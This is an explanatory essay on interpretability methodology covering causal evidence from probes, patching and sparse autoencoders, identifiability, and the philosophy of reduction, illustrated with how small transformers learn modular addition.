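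A counterfactual claim concerns a single run. Suppose a model receives "The plot drags, but I loved every minute" and outputs "recommended". The claim might be that it would have output "avoid" if the sentiment reading at layer 12 had been negative. Pearl's procedure for such claims has three steps: inferring from the actual run everything that should stay fixed (abduction), changing the variable (action), and computing what follows (prediction). Joshi and colleagues hold that activation patching supplies only the action step, because the other two require a structural model of how the variables interact. They conclude that most counterfactual claims in interpretability are really claims about interventions.

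That seems too strict for activations. The weights, the prompt and any random seed determine a network's run, so a researcher can hold them constant while changing one activation, whereas a doctor cannot return a patient to an earlier state and try a different treatment. The new output is what the prompt would have produced under that edit. (One of the open questions Joshi and colleagues list is when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide.) The difficulty returns when the claim is about the concept rather than the activation. "If the review had been negative" could mean replacing "loved" with "hated", dropping the second half of the sentence, or reading it as sarcasm. Each would give a different activation, and rerunning the network cannot settle which change the claim is about.

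### An accurate probe of something the model ignores

In this invented example, a model reads a review and writes either "recommended" or "avoid". It gives "recommended" a probability of 0.9 after a positive review and 0.1 after a negative one. A researcher has 1,000 film and hotel reviews. Most of the film reviews are positive, and most of the hotel reviews are negative.

| | Positive | Negative |
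|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 470 | 30 |
| Hotel reviews | 30 | 470 |

The researcher trains a sentiment probe on layer 12 at the last token of each review. At that position, the layer holds the topic but not yet the sentiment, which a later attention head collects from the earlier words. The topic lies along a direction t, with a value of +2 for films and −2 for hotels. The probe learns to predict "positive" whenever the value along t is positive, and it classifies 940 of the 1,000 reviews correctly (94%).

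The same direction also predicts the model's verdict:

P(recommended | t = +2) = (470 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.1) / 500 = 0.852

P(recommended | t = −2) = (30 × 0.9 + 470 × 0.1) / 500 = 0.148

Now the researcher sets t by hand on all 1,000 reviews. The later attention head still reads the sentiment from the words, so the model's verdicts stay as they were:

P(recommended | do(t := +2)) = P(recommended | do(t := −2)) = (500 × 0.9 + 500 × 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.5

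Going by observation alone, the direction seems to make a difference of 70 percentage points, but changing it makes no difference at all.

Better data would have exposed this mistake without any intervention. If half the films and half the hotels had good reviews, the probe's accuracy would drop to 50%. But balanced data cannot show whether the model uses the information a probe reads. Layer 12 might also contain sentiment information that no later layer uses. A probe for that information would be accurate on balanced reviews, but editing the information would not change the model's output.

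An edit that has no effect does not by itself show that the network lacks a concept. Lin and Liu note that ablating a neuron may do nothing because the network spreads the concept over many neurons. Here the null result shows that the model's verdicts do not depend on t at that position, but it does not show whether the model represents sentiment elsewhere.

### What each method can support

Joshi and colleagues compare what researchers would like to conclude from common methods with what the evidence supports. The table adapts their comparison and adds probes and steering, which they discuss separately. Steering a model means adding a multiple of some direction to its activations.

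| Method | What people want to conclude | What the evidence supports | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | The model computes with this concept | A classifier can read the concept from the activations | Association |
| Sparse autoencoder | These directions match a unique set of concepts | This sparse dictionary reconstructs the activations well | Association |
| Automatic label | The direction stands for the concept in the label | The label predicts where the direction is active in new text | Association |
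| Circuit found by ablation | This circuit is a key mediator of the behaviour | Ablating it changes the behaviour on the tested prompts | Intervention |
| Steering | The model has an internal variable for this concept | Adding the direction shifts the behaviour | Intervention |

The rungs in the last column are for typical uses. A researcher who ablates a sparse autoencoder's directions, for example, has interventional evidence about them. For circuits, Joshi and colleagues stress the difference between a sufficient cause and a necessary one. Patching a set of components may be enough to change an answer, but the model could also have produced the answer through other components. They endorse Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda's recommendation to test in both directions, restoring components in a corrupted run and corrupting them in a normal one.

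### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of directions, too many to label by hand, so a language model usually writes each label after reading texts on which the direction is active. To score the label, a language model reads other texts with certain tokens marked and judges from the label whether the direction is active on those tokens. A high score shows that the label predicts the direction's activity.

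Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether automated interpretability scores depend on the network having learned anything. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made versions with random weights. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent input tokens, and randomised the rest. They also tested the models as they were before training. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different input each time it appeared.

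They then trained sparse autoencoders on each version. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many directions as the activation had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. They sampled 100 directions from each autoencoder and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write and test the labels. In the largest model they tested, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The curves were less alike in the smallest models, where labels for the random versions scored relatively low.

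The example directions suggest why. In an untrained Pythia model, one direction was active on the token "trainers" in separate passages about a tennis club, training simulators and Asics shoes. A network with random weights still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find directions for single words, and a language model can easily describe them. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each direction's activity was spread over different tokens, and found that the spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models but not in the random ones. Only the trained network had directions that were active on many different tokens and whose labels still predicted their activity well.

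So the scores did not reflect a real difference between the networks. Heap and colleagues state that sparse autoencoders may still find meaningful features in trained models, but that a high average score does not prove that they have.

*SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a similar comparison on the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. The autoencoders for the trained network did much better on most measures, but only slightly better on automatic labels. This supports the narrow conclusion about labels and counts against any broader claim that sparse autoencoders cannot distinguish trained networks from random ones. The random network did score higher on one measure, however. A probe on the full activations was 94% accurate for the trained network and 84% accurate for the random one, so much of the information a probe detects may come from the input text rather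 than from anything the network learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network, mainly Google's Gemma-2-2B, but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values or limited how far training could move them from those values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for automatic labels, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test that used the directions to edit the model's factual knowledge, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. The editing result is more worrying because it involves interventions, and these worked about equally well with directions that training could hardly adjust.

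Only part of each autoencoder was random, and the rest could still learn. In one version, the directions could also move, as long as their cosine similarity to their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or more. This limit lets a unit-length direction gain a component of up to 0.6 at right angles to its starting point, which leaves room for a good deal of learning.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, so they could check which ones the autoencoders recovered. When some directions were much more common than others, as they are in practice, the autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variance in the activations. But three of the four designs recovered 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the directions that generated the data.

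### Estimands and identifiability

Statisticians have terms for what goes wrong in these cases. An estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly, and an estimator is a procedure for approximating it from data. In the invented case, the researcher wanted to know how much the direction t affects the verdict. The estimand is

Δ = P(recommended | do(t := +2)) − P(recommended | do(t := −2))

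and its value is 0. The probe's accuracy estimates something else, namely how well t predicts the sentiment labels.

A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence could determine its value. Two hypotheses m and m′ are equivalent, written m ~ m′, if they predict the same results for every observation and experiment the researcher can make. A quantity Q is identifiable if equivalent hypotheses always give it the same value, so that m ~ m′ implies Q(m) = Q(m′). When the evidence cannot single out one hypothesis, it may still single out a set of equivalent ones, and researchers then call the answer identifiable up to that equivalence.

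For example, imagine a second network that ignores sentiment and judges by topic alone. It gives "recommended" a probability of 0.852 for every film and 0.148 for every hotel. The direction t correlates with the verdict exactly as it does in the first network, and the probe is again 94% accurate. These observations do not identify Δ, because they are the same for both networks even though Δ is 0 in one and 0.704 in the other. Collecting more reviews of the same kind would not help, but setting t by hand would identify Δ.

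What a researcher can identify depends on what they are able to do. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Nobody can tell which is which by looking at them or weighing them, but they can by using a magnet.

Even evidence from the right rung of the ladder may fit several answers, just as different circuits can pass the same tests on one network. Autoencoders show how this happens. Suppose r turns an activation into a list of coordinates and q turns the coordinates back into the activation. Let a be any reversible way of mixing the coordinates. Applying a⁻¹ after r and a before q leaves the reconstruction unchanged, because the two cancel out. One solution might therefore have separate coordinates for speech and music, while another reconstructs the activation equally well but blends the two in both coordinates. A penalty that favours sparse coordinates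 rules out many such blends, since blending usually makes more coordinates nonzero. But Joshi and colleagues point out that different sparse solutions can achieve similar scores, so the penalty does not guarantee a unique answer.

Extra structure in the data can sometimes guarantee that a method recovers the concepts a model represents. In earlier work, Joshi and others developed sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in one or more concepts. If the differences vary enough, a theorem shows that the method recovers the varying concepts up to their order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together, for example, the method cannot separate them. Even perfect recovery would only identify the representation, and researchers would still have to intervene on it to find out whether the model uses it.

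How precisely a researcher needs to identify a representation depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that for a two-way classifier, it is enough to identify the representation up to transformations that keep the two classes linearly separable. Steering may only require identifying the subspace for a group of related concepts. Changing one stored fact requires identifying the individual coordinates.

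### How well researchers' claims match their evidence

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often the language of interpretability papers goes beyond the evidence. Claude Opus 4.5, with human oversight, extracted the claims and assigned each one two rungs, a method rung based on the experiment and a claim rung based on the wording. "Predicts" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. Probing gives only associational evidence, so a probe result reported with the word "encodes" had a gap of two rungs.

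Of the 185 scorable claims, 53.5% were worded above their method's rung, 41.1% by one rung and 12.4% by two. These gaps were about as common in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain them. The average rate of gaps was highest in papers on circuit discovery, at 64%, and lowest in applied work, at 35%.

These figures are approximate. When seven language models classified the same claims with identical instructions, the share with gaps ranged from 34% to 66% across models, and all seven agreed on the wording's rung for only about a third of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 itself found gaps in 42% when it worked from a fixed prompt. Agreement on the wording ratings fell below the minimum the researchers had set in advance. Human checkers compared 43 of the claims with the original papers and found no errors in 84%.

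A deeper problem is that researchers use the same verb in different senses. Joshi and colleagues place "encodes" on the counterfactual rung in their codebook, but they place "X encodes Y" on the association rung in the checklist they offer to authors. Many interpretability researchers use the word in the weaker sense, for which a probe would be adequate evidence. Joshi and colleagues accept that they measured how readers could interpret a claim, not what its authors meant. They also say that nobody should cite the rate as a sign that the findings are unreliable. For example, one paper in their sample claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm, which was a stronger claim than its evidence supported, yet several groups had independently replicated its results.

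Lin and Liu looked for identification assumptions, the conditions under which an experiment would establish a causal claim. For activation patching, these include that the proposed circuit contains all the relevant pathways, that the patch activates no other pathways, and that the measured score captures the behaviour of interest. One coder read ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. None tested an assumption directly, though three included a partial check. Five treated a score, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as support for a causal claim without saying what else would have to be true. Three others did so in part. The remaining two distinguished the score from the causal claim, and both were studies of how such methods fail.

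Two coders then repeated the exercise on 30 papers. They found no dedicated section in any of them, and found scores used in place of assumptions in 19 or 26 papers, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. But the coders only had titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have seen a section in the body of a paper. The evidence that such sections are absent therefore comes from the ten papers, which Lin and Liu chose deliberately rather than at random. The coders also had low agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu acknowledge these limits and do not offer the counts as estimates for the whole field.

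Their proposal does not depend on the counts. They want authors to say in the paper's abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test or stress at least one, and explain what would follow if the important ones were false. Their example is a well-known circuit in GPT-2 that identifies which person in a sentence receives something. Its discoverers would have had to state, and then test, two assumptions: that the circuit contained all the pathways for the task, and that patching it activated no others. Reviewers would then have had specific assumptions to check a year before Makelov and colleagues documented the problem with parallel pathways.

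### Whether a working method needs a guarantee

An engineer might object that all this is unnecessary if a method works. Joshi and colleagues take the objection seriously, noting that concepts extracted from a chess program have helped grandmasters play better, that steering can make a model refuse requests, and that probes can predict whether a statement is true. Researchers in the pragmatic interpretability programme likewise judge methods by how well they perform on chosen tasks.

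Joshi and colleagues answer that success on one set of inputs may not carry over to others. They cite edits to a model's factual knowledge that stopped working when someone rephrased the question, and probes that failed on new kinds of data. They argue that researchers can use identifiability to determine which assumption to check and what failure to expect if it is false.

In the invented case, the probe classifies sentiment well as long as people like the films and dislike the hotels. A company that only wanted to sort such reviews would need to know that the mix of reviews was stable, which it could monitor by checking a sample by hand. It would not need to know whether the model uses t. The objection is right about uses like this, which rely on an association under familiar conditions. But editing t would not make the model less negative, however accurate the probe had been. And someone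 who knew that the probe detects the topic could predict that it would fail once the company added reviews of a popular hotel chain.

Researchers have reason to know what a method measures, but that does not show that every application needs a theorem. A theorem helps only if its assumptions hold where people use the method, and those assumptions can be as hard to check as the method itself. Direct tests on varied inputs also provide evidence. Joshi and colleagues call such tests complementary to their framework, and concede that nobody has yet shown that the framework predicts failures in advance.

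## What it means to reduce a network's behaviour to its parts

An intervention can show that a network's output depends on some internal value. But that value results from many weights and earlier activations, so a researcher can always ask for a lower-level explanation. The term "reductionism" covers several questions, including whether that explanation would be better.

### Three claims called reductionism

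The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) describes reductionism as a set of ontological, epistemological and methodological claims about how scientific domains relate. For neural networks, they amount to roughly this:

- Ontological reductionism: a network consists of nothing but its parts, and the parts and their arrangement fix everything it does.
- Methodological reductionism: researchers should study a network by taking it apart.
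- Explanatory reductionism: the best explanation of what a network does is the one that cites its lowest-level parts.

Ontological reductionism is uncontroversial for neural networks, though philosophers still debate it for minds. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, a network is a deterministic mathematical function. The complaint that interpretability is too reductionist must therefore be about method or explanation.

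Ontological reductionism does not imply explanatory reductionism. Hilary Putnam illustrated this with a board that has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch wide. A rigid cube fifteen-sixteenths of an inch wide goes through the square hole but not the round one, because each face of the cube measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner and neither the cube nor the board bends. In principle, someone could derive the same result from the positions and forces of all the particles, but the derivation would bury the relevant facts under irrelevant ones and apply only to that particular cube.

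An explanatory reductionist can answer that the particle account contains more information, including how hard someone would have to push before the cube cracked. Both sides can accept that cubes consist of particles, but they disagree about what makes an explanation better. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, side with Putnam about networks because they think a complete mathematical description of a language model would not by itself explain its behaviour.

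### Nagel, Kim and Bickle

Ernest Nagel gave the classic account of reduction in *The Structure of Science* (1961). Like Hempel's account of explanation, it relies on derivation. A higher-level theory reduces to a lower-level one if its laws follow from the lower-level laws together with bridge principles, which connect the vocabularies of the two theories. In the textbook version, as *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction* states it, every concept F in the higher-level laws needs a lower-level concept P that applies to exactly the same things:

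∀x (Fx ⇔ Px)

The match also has to hold by natural necessity and not by coincidence.

The ideal gas law is the usual example of reduction. The theory of molecules in motion implies that pV = ⅔NE for a gas of N molecules with average kinetic energy E. This equation does not include the temperature T, but substituting the bridge principle E = (3/2)kT, where k is a constant, gives pV = NkT, which is the gas law. The law can therefore be derived from what goes on inside a gas, which Siegel and Craver said the law cannot explain.

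Jaegwon Kim thought that bridge principles fail to explain why the properties they link go together. His alternative, functional reduction, has three steps. Scientists first define the higher-level property by its causal role, then find what fills that role in a given system, and finally explain how it does so. For example, a gene is defined as whatever passes on inherited traits, DNA turned out to fill that role, and the structure of DNA explains how it gets copied. Kim's model allows different things to fill the same role in different systems.

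Of the three, John Bickle is the closest to explanatory reductionism. He bases his account on the practice of molecular neuroscientists, who intervene on cells or molecules and then track the animal's behaviour. For example, mice that lack the usual forms of a protein called CREB remember a lesson soon after training but have largely forgotten it by the next day. Bickle holds that once scientists have established such a link, they have explained the behaviour directly at the molecular level. In his view, psychological explanations can still suggest what to look for, but they no longer explain the behaviour themselves.

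### The argument from multiple realisation

The main argument against reduction comes from Putnam, writing in the 1960s, and from Jerry Fodor's paper *Special Sciences* (1974). In outline, it goes as follows:

1. Physically very different things can realise the same higher-level kind.
2. So the only physical description that fits all and only the members of that kind is a long disjunction, "P₁ or P₂ or P₃ ...".
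3. Such a disjunction is not a scientific kind and does not appear in scientific laws.
4. Reduction requires bridge principles that match each higher-level kind with a lower-level kind.
5. Therefore the higher-level science does not reduce to the lower-level one.

Fodor's example was Gresham's law, the economic generalisation that bad money drives out good. Coins, strings of shells and signed cheques can all be money, but they have no interesting physical properties in common.

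Philosophers have challenged each of the premises. McGrath and Russin (2024) report in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* that most analytic philosophers accept that minds could be multiply realised, but that the actual cases people cite are controversial. Bickle, for example, argues that the molecular machinery of long-term memory is much the same in sea slugs, flies and mice. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), drawing on Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, cautions against reading the first premise too broadly, because evidence that several implementations can play a role is not by itself evidence that any material could.

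Kim attacked the argument's third premise, using the example of jade. Two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, are both called jade, so a geologist can't learn about nephrite by testing jadeite. If pain is like jade, there are no general laws of pain to reduce, only separate sciences of human pain, octopus pain and so on, each of which could reduce to its own physical basis. Fodor replied that pain is not like jade, because generalisations about pain do hold across its realisers. Other philosophers suggest splitting the higher-level kind into functional sub-types, since things that differ physically usually behave differently under some conditions. Each sub-type could then have its own bridge principle.

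The fourth premise is true of the textbook version of Nagel's model but not of Kim's, which does not require a single lower-level match. Nagel himself did not insist that every bridge principle hold in both directions.

Even if the argument from multiple realisation succeeds, it does not show that psychologists can ignore brains. McGrath and Russin think many people have concluded that it does, and they trace the mistake to Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's influential 1988 paper, which dismissed neural networks as mere implementations of symbolic programs. McGrath and Russin use chess as a counterexample. People can play it with wooden pieces, coconuts or software, so no physical property defines a pawn. But someone trying to work out the rules by watching a game would learn something from seeing that all the pieces in the front row are the same size and shape. Multiple realisation is therefore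 not an objection to methodological reductionism.

Some multiple realisation comes automatically in neural networks. *From cacophony to hierarchy* treats Marr's levels as many-to-one maps, from physical states to states of an algorithm and from those to a function. On this view, different implementations share an algorithm simply because someone has grouped them together. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the outputs. This doesn't support Fodor's argument, because "the same weights in some order" is a simple lower-level description that covers all the variants. His argument requires realisers that have little in common, and whether trained networks differ that much is an empirical question.

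### How a small transformer adds modulo 113

Researchers have examined this question most closely in networks that do modular addition. Adding modulo 113 is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 − 113 = 37.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It learned to answer nearly all the other pairs correctly. They then worked out how it did this and described a three-step procedure.

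The network first places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle w_k·a, where w_k = 2πk/113, and its coordinates are cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a). The network used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With k = 14, each step from one number to the next is 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6°. After whole turns are dropped, 100 lies at 140.2° and 50 at 70.1°:

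- cos(w·100) = −0.768 and sin(w·100) = 0.640
- cos(w·50) = 0.341 and sin(w·50) = 0.940

The network then combines the two numbers according to the standard identities for the sum of two angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = (−0.768)(0.341) − (0.640)(0.940) ≈ −0.86

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb) = (0.640)(0.341) + (−0.768)(0.940) ≈ −0.50

These are the coordinates of a point at 210.3°, which is where 37 lies on this circle.

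Finally, the network gives every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which it can compute from the values it already has:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other number. But on one circle the difference can be tiny. On the circle for k = 14, the number 45 is only 3.2° from 37, so it scores 0.998. Adding the scores from all five circles separates them. With equal weight for each circle, the totals are:

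| Frequency k | Score for 37 | Score for 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

Nanda and colleagues supported this account partly by measuring how well the formulas fit the network. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits, the raw scores it gives to the possible answers. The angle-sum identities also appeared in the activations. For k = 14, one direction in the neurons' activations was close to 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb). The identity requires the two coefficients to be equal in magnitude, and they nearly were, although nothing in the training procedure imposed this.

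A good fit is only associational evidence, so they also ran ablations. The intact network's loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

| Change to the network | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with trigonometric formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions for the five frequencies | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |
| Remove everything except the key frequencies from the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

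A network that guessed uniformly among the 113 answers would have a loss of about 4.73, so removing the ten directions left it worse than guessing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. These tests show that the trigonometric components are necessary and nearly sufficient for the network's performance.

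Some ablations slightly improved the network's performance, which means the formulas describe a cleaner procedure than the one the network carries out. The account leaves out some noise, and 79 of the neurons did not fit it well. Since the network was almost perfectly accurate, these omissions matter much less here than they would for a network whose mistakes needed explaining.

The account also explained grokking, a delayed jump in accuracy during training. The network got its training pairs right early on, but its accuracy on new pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data and then rose suddenly. Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could measure how much earlier versions relied on them. The trigonometric circuit had formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on new pairs was still poor, so testing the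 network's answers could not have revealed the change. The jump came afterwards, as a penalty on large weights removed what the network had memorised.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They reported that some networks use a different procedure from the one Nanda and colleagues had found. They called the earlier procedure the "clock" and the different one the "pizza". Both procedures first place the numbers on circles. The clock then adds the two angles, which requires multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other, whereas the pizza averages the two points.

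An ordinary clock face shows how averaging can work. The pairs 1 and 3 and 12 and 4 both sum to 4 on a 12-hour clock. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2 o'clock, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4, though it is closer to the centre. Another pair with the same sum, 10 and 6, has its midpoint in the opposite direction, towards 8. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on a single line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by identifying the line. In general, the midpoint is

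cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The first factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are, and it is zero when they are directly opposite each other on the circle. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre of the clock, although 1 + 7 = 8 and 2 + 8 = 10. A network that averages should therefore do badly on pairs that are almost opposite each other, and it needs other circles to make up for this.

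Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the procedures apart. The clock's scores are cos(w(a + b − c)), and the pizza's are the same scores multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. They tested a network with constant attention, which always weights both numbers equally. When this network ran on a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, and the clock formula explained about 75%. The network was 33% accurate on one circle, with accuracy falling to zero at particular distances between the two numbers, and 91% accurate on three. In a network with ordinary attention, accuracy did not depend on the distance.

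Zhong and colleagues found that some networks used several procedures side by side. They also found that a network's width and the strength of its attention determined which procedure it learned, with sharp transitions between the two procedures.

### One procedure or several

Later work has questioned whether the clock and pizza algorithms are really different. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of both kinds and networks without attention, with one to four layers. They concluded that all these networks use versions of one abstract algorithm, much as two programs can perform the same search while storing their data differently.

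The algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Any whole number from 0 to 90 can be identified by its remainders on division by 7 and by 13, because 7 × 13 = 91. For example, only 10 leaves remainders of 3 and 10. Each remainder narrows the candidates to a group, and only one number belongs to both groups. Since 113 is prime, it can't be split up like this, but each circle still puts the candidates into approximate groups of near neighbours. On the circle for k = 14, the neighbours of 37 are 29 and 45, and the other circles rule them out. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles needed to separate the correct answer clearly from the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the number they found in trained networks grew at about that rate.

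In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, an overlapping team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examined the inputs to neurons in one of the clock networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. For neurons that shared a frequency, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, and in those dimensions the points formed the filled disc that averaging produces. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern. The team concluded that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

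This conclusion seems too strong. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied networks that add modulo 59, not the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. They also looked at the inputs to the neurons, before negative values are set to zero, whereas Nanda and colleagues fitted their formulas to the neurons' outputs. Setting negative values to zero can turn a simple sum of waves into products of waves, so both descriptions may be accurate. The networks that Zhong and colleagues compared also differed in their final scores. On a scale where 0 means that the score for the right answer depends entirely on the distance between the two numbers, one network was at 0.17 and the other at 0.85. The dispute is mostly about where in the network the sum a + b first appears. Everyone agrees that the numbers start on circles and that the scores depend on cos(w(a + b − c)).

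In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed how individual neurons can together produce this formula. They studied networks with one layer of 512 neurons and no attention. After training, each neuron had one frequency w and one phase φ, which shifts its waves. Its input was close to a multiple of cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), and its output weight for the answer c was close to a multiple of cos(wc + 2φ). Neurons that shared a frequency had phases spread evenly around the circle.

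The rest is algebra, at least for neurons that square their input, which He and colleagues used for their theory because they are easier to analyse. Squaring the input, multiplying by the output weight and averaging over evenly spread phases gives

cos²(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b − c))

because every other term contains φ and averages to zero. Each neuron on its own gives an unreliable answer, but the errors cancel. The second factor is the score that Nanda and colleagues found, and the first is the pizza's distance factor, squared instead of taken as an absolute value.

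He and colleagues also analysed where the frequencies come from. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, and the one with the largest initial amplitude and best-aligned initial phase outgrows the others. Which frequencies the network ends up using therefore depends largely on its random starting weights.

These results generalise only so far. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and trigonometric identities even in a model that adds pictures of numbers. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) showed that a single neuron trained on the task need not settle on one frequency. McCracken and colleagues also report that Dashiell Stander and colleagues cast doubt on an attempt to extend the clock to other mathematical operations by finding that networks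 trained to combine permutations (reorderings of a list) had learned something else.

### Whether this is a reduction

The account comes close to meeting Nagel's conditions for the single network that Nanda and colleagues studied. A bridge principle might state that the network represents a number on circle 14 if and only if its activations contain the cosine and sine of that number's angle. One can derive from such principles and the weights that the network adds modulo 113. The derivation is approximate because some steps rest on fitted formulas. The algebra of He and colleagues is closer to a proper deduction, but it is exact only for idealised networks.

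The bridge principle does not carry over to other networks, since another network might not use a circle with frequency 14. A more general principle could refer to "some set of circles", which would probably cover most networks trained with these teams' methods. It would still not cover every system that adds modulo 113. A network could store all 12,769 answers in a table, and a pocket calculator adds in binary and then takes the remainder.

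Kim's model of reduction fits this case better. The role is to return a + b modulo 113, the trigonometric circuit performs that role in this network, and the trigonometric identities explain how. Other networks can perform the same role with different circuits without casting doubt on this explanation. The explanation is weakest for the 79 neurons that the formulas do not describe well.

Nanda and colleagues also worked much as Bickle recommends, intervening on the network's insides and tracking its performance. This was the right method, but it led to an explanation well above the level of the network's smallest parts. The network has more than 200,000 weights, and the explanation mentions hardly any of them individually. It describes circles, angles and frequencies, each spread over dozens of neurons. An explanatory reductionist could say, correctly in a sense, that these are only abbreviations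 for facts about weights, but someone who had the weights without the abbreviations would understand the network no better than anyone did before Nanda and colleagues began.

Whether the case supports Fodor depends on which systems one compares. If the kind is everything that adds modulo 113, including calculators and lookup tables, its members have about as little in common as coins and cheques, and his first two premises look right. But the clock and the pizza, two algorithms that trained networks learn, both use circles, sines and a final cosine score, so a short description covers both, and McCracken and colleagues have proposed one. If they are right, the second premise fails for these networks.

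The clock and the pizza also support the reply that appeals to functional sub-types. A clock network and a pizza network can both answer every question correctly, but their scores differ, because only the pizza's depend strongly on the distance between the two numbers. The networks look like two realisations of one function if only their answers count. A researcher who also counted the difference in scores as part of what the networks do could define two narrower functions and match each with its own procedure.

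## Whether high-level explanations need a low-level account beneath them

A high-level explanation might need a low-level account as evidence that it is true, or to answer questions it leaves open. The explanation of modular addition is about circles and angles, but much of the evidence for it came from neurons and activations. Doctors knew that aspirin relieves pain for decades before John Vane showed how in 1971. They did not need his biochemistry to establish that the drug worked, but they needed it to understand why it also irritates the stomach.

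### Marr's three levels

Discussions of this question usually start from David Marr's three levels of analysis. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. The algorithmic level describes how it represents numbers and what steps it follows. To add 89 and 12, a register that uses decimal first adds 9 and 2, writes 1 and carries 1, while one that uses binary adds 1011001 and 0001100 to get 1100101. At the implementation level, gears or silicon circuits carry out the steps.

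Marr recommended starting at the highest level. He thought that to understand how birds fly, one should begin with aerodynamics rather than feathers. But he wanted an account at all three levels, and findings at one level narrow the options at the others. For example, someone who knows that a register's circuits have only two states has reason to expect binary arithmetic.

The scheme fits the network that adds modulo 113 quite well. Its function is modular addition, its algorithm uses circles, and its neurons and weights implement the algorithm. Researchers disagree about how to apply the levels to neural networks in general. Jessica Hamrick and Shakir Mohamed applied them to the learning process, using the example of a deep Q-network, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. They took the computational level to be the task of choosing the actions that maximise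 reward, the algorithm to be the training algorithm, and the implementation to include the architecture and the optimiser. Davies and Khakzar object that this leaves out what the trained network represents and what procedure it has learned. They apply the levels to the trained network, but add that this achieves little until somebody has interpreted the network, because before then one can only call the activations "representations" and the whole computation "the algorithm".

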